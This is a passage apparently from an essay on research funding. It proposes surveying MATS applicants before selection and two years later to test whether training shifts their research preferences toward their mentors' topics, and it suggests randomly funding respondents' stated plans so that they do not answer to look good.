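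Unrestricted money would not remove a preference that someone had already learned. To detect learned preferences, the investigator should ask applicants to a training programme the same questions before they are accepted or rejected and again two years later. MATS would suit this well because it rejects many applicants. Transformer reports that MATS applications have risen about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. As with grants, the fairest comparison would be between applicants who were barely accepted and those who were barely rejected. If the accepted group's preferences moved further towards their mentors' topics than the rejected group's did, the training probably changed them.

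People may also answer a hypothetical question in a way that makes them look good. A donor could discourage this by promising in advance to pick several respondents at random and fund the plans they describe. Anyone who answered to impress the investigators would then risk having to spend five years on that plan.
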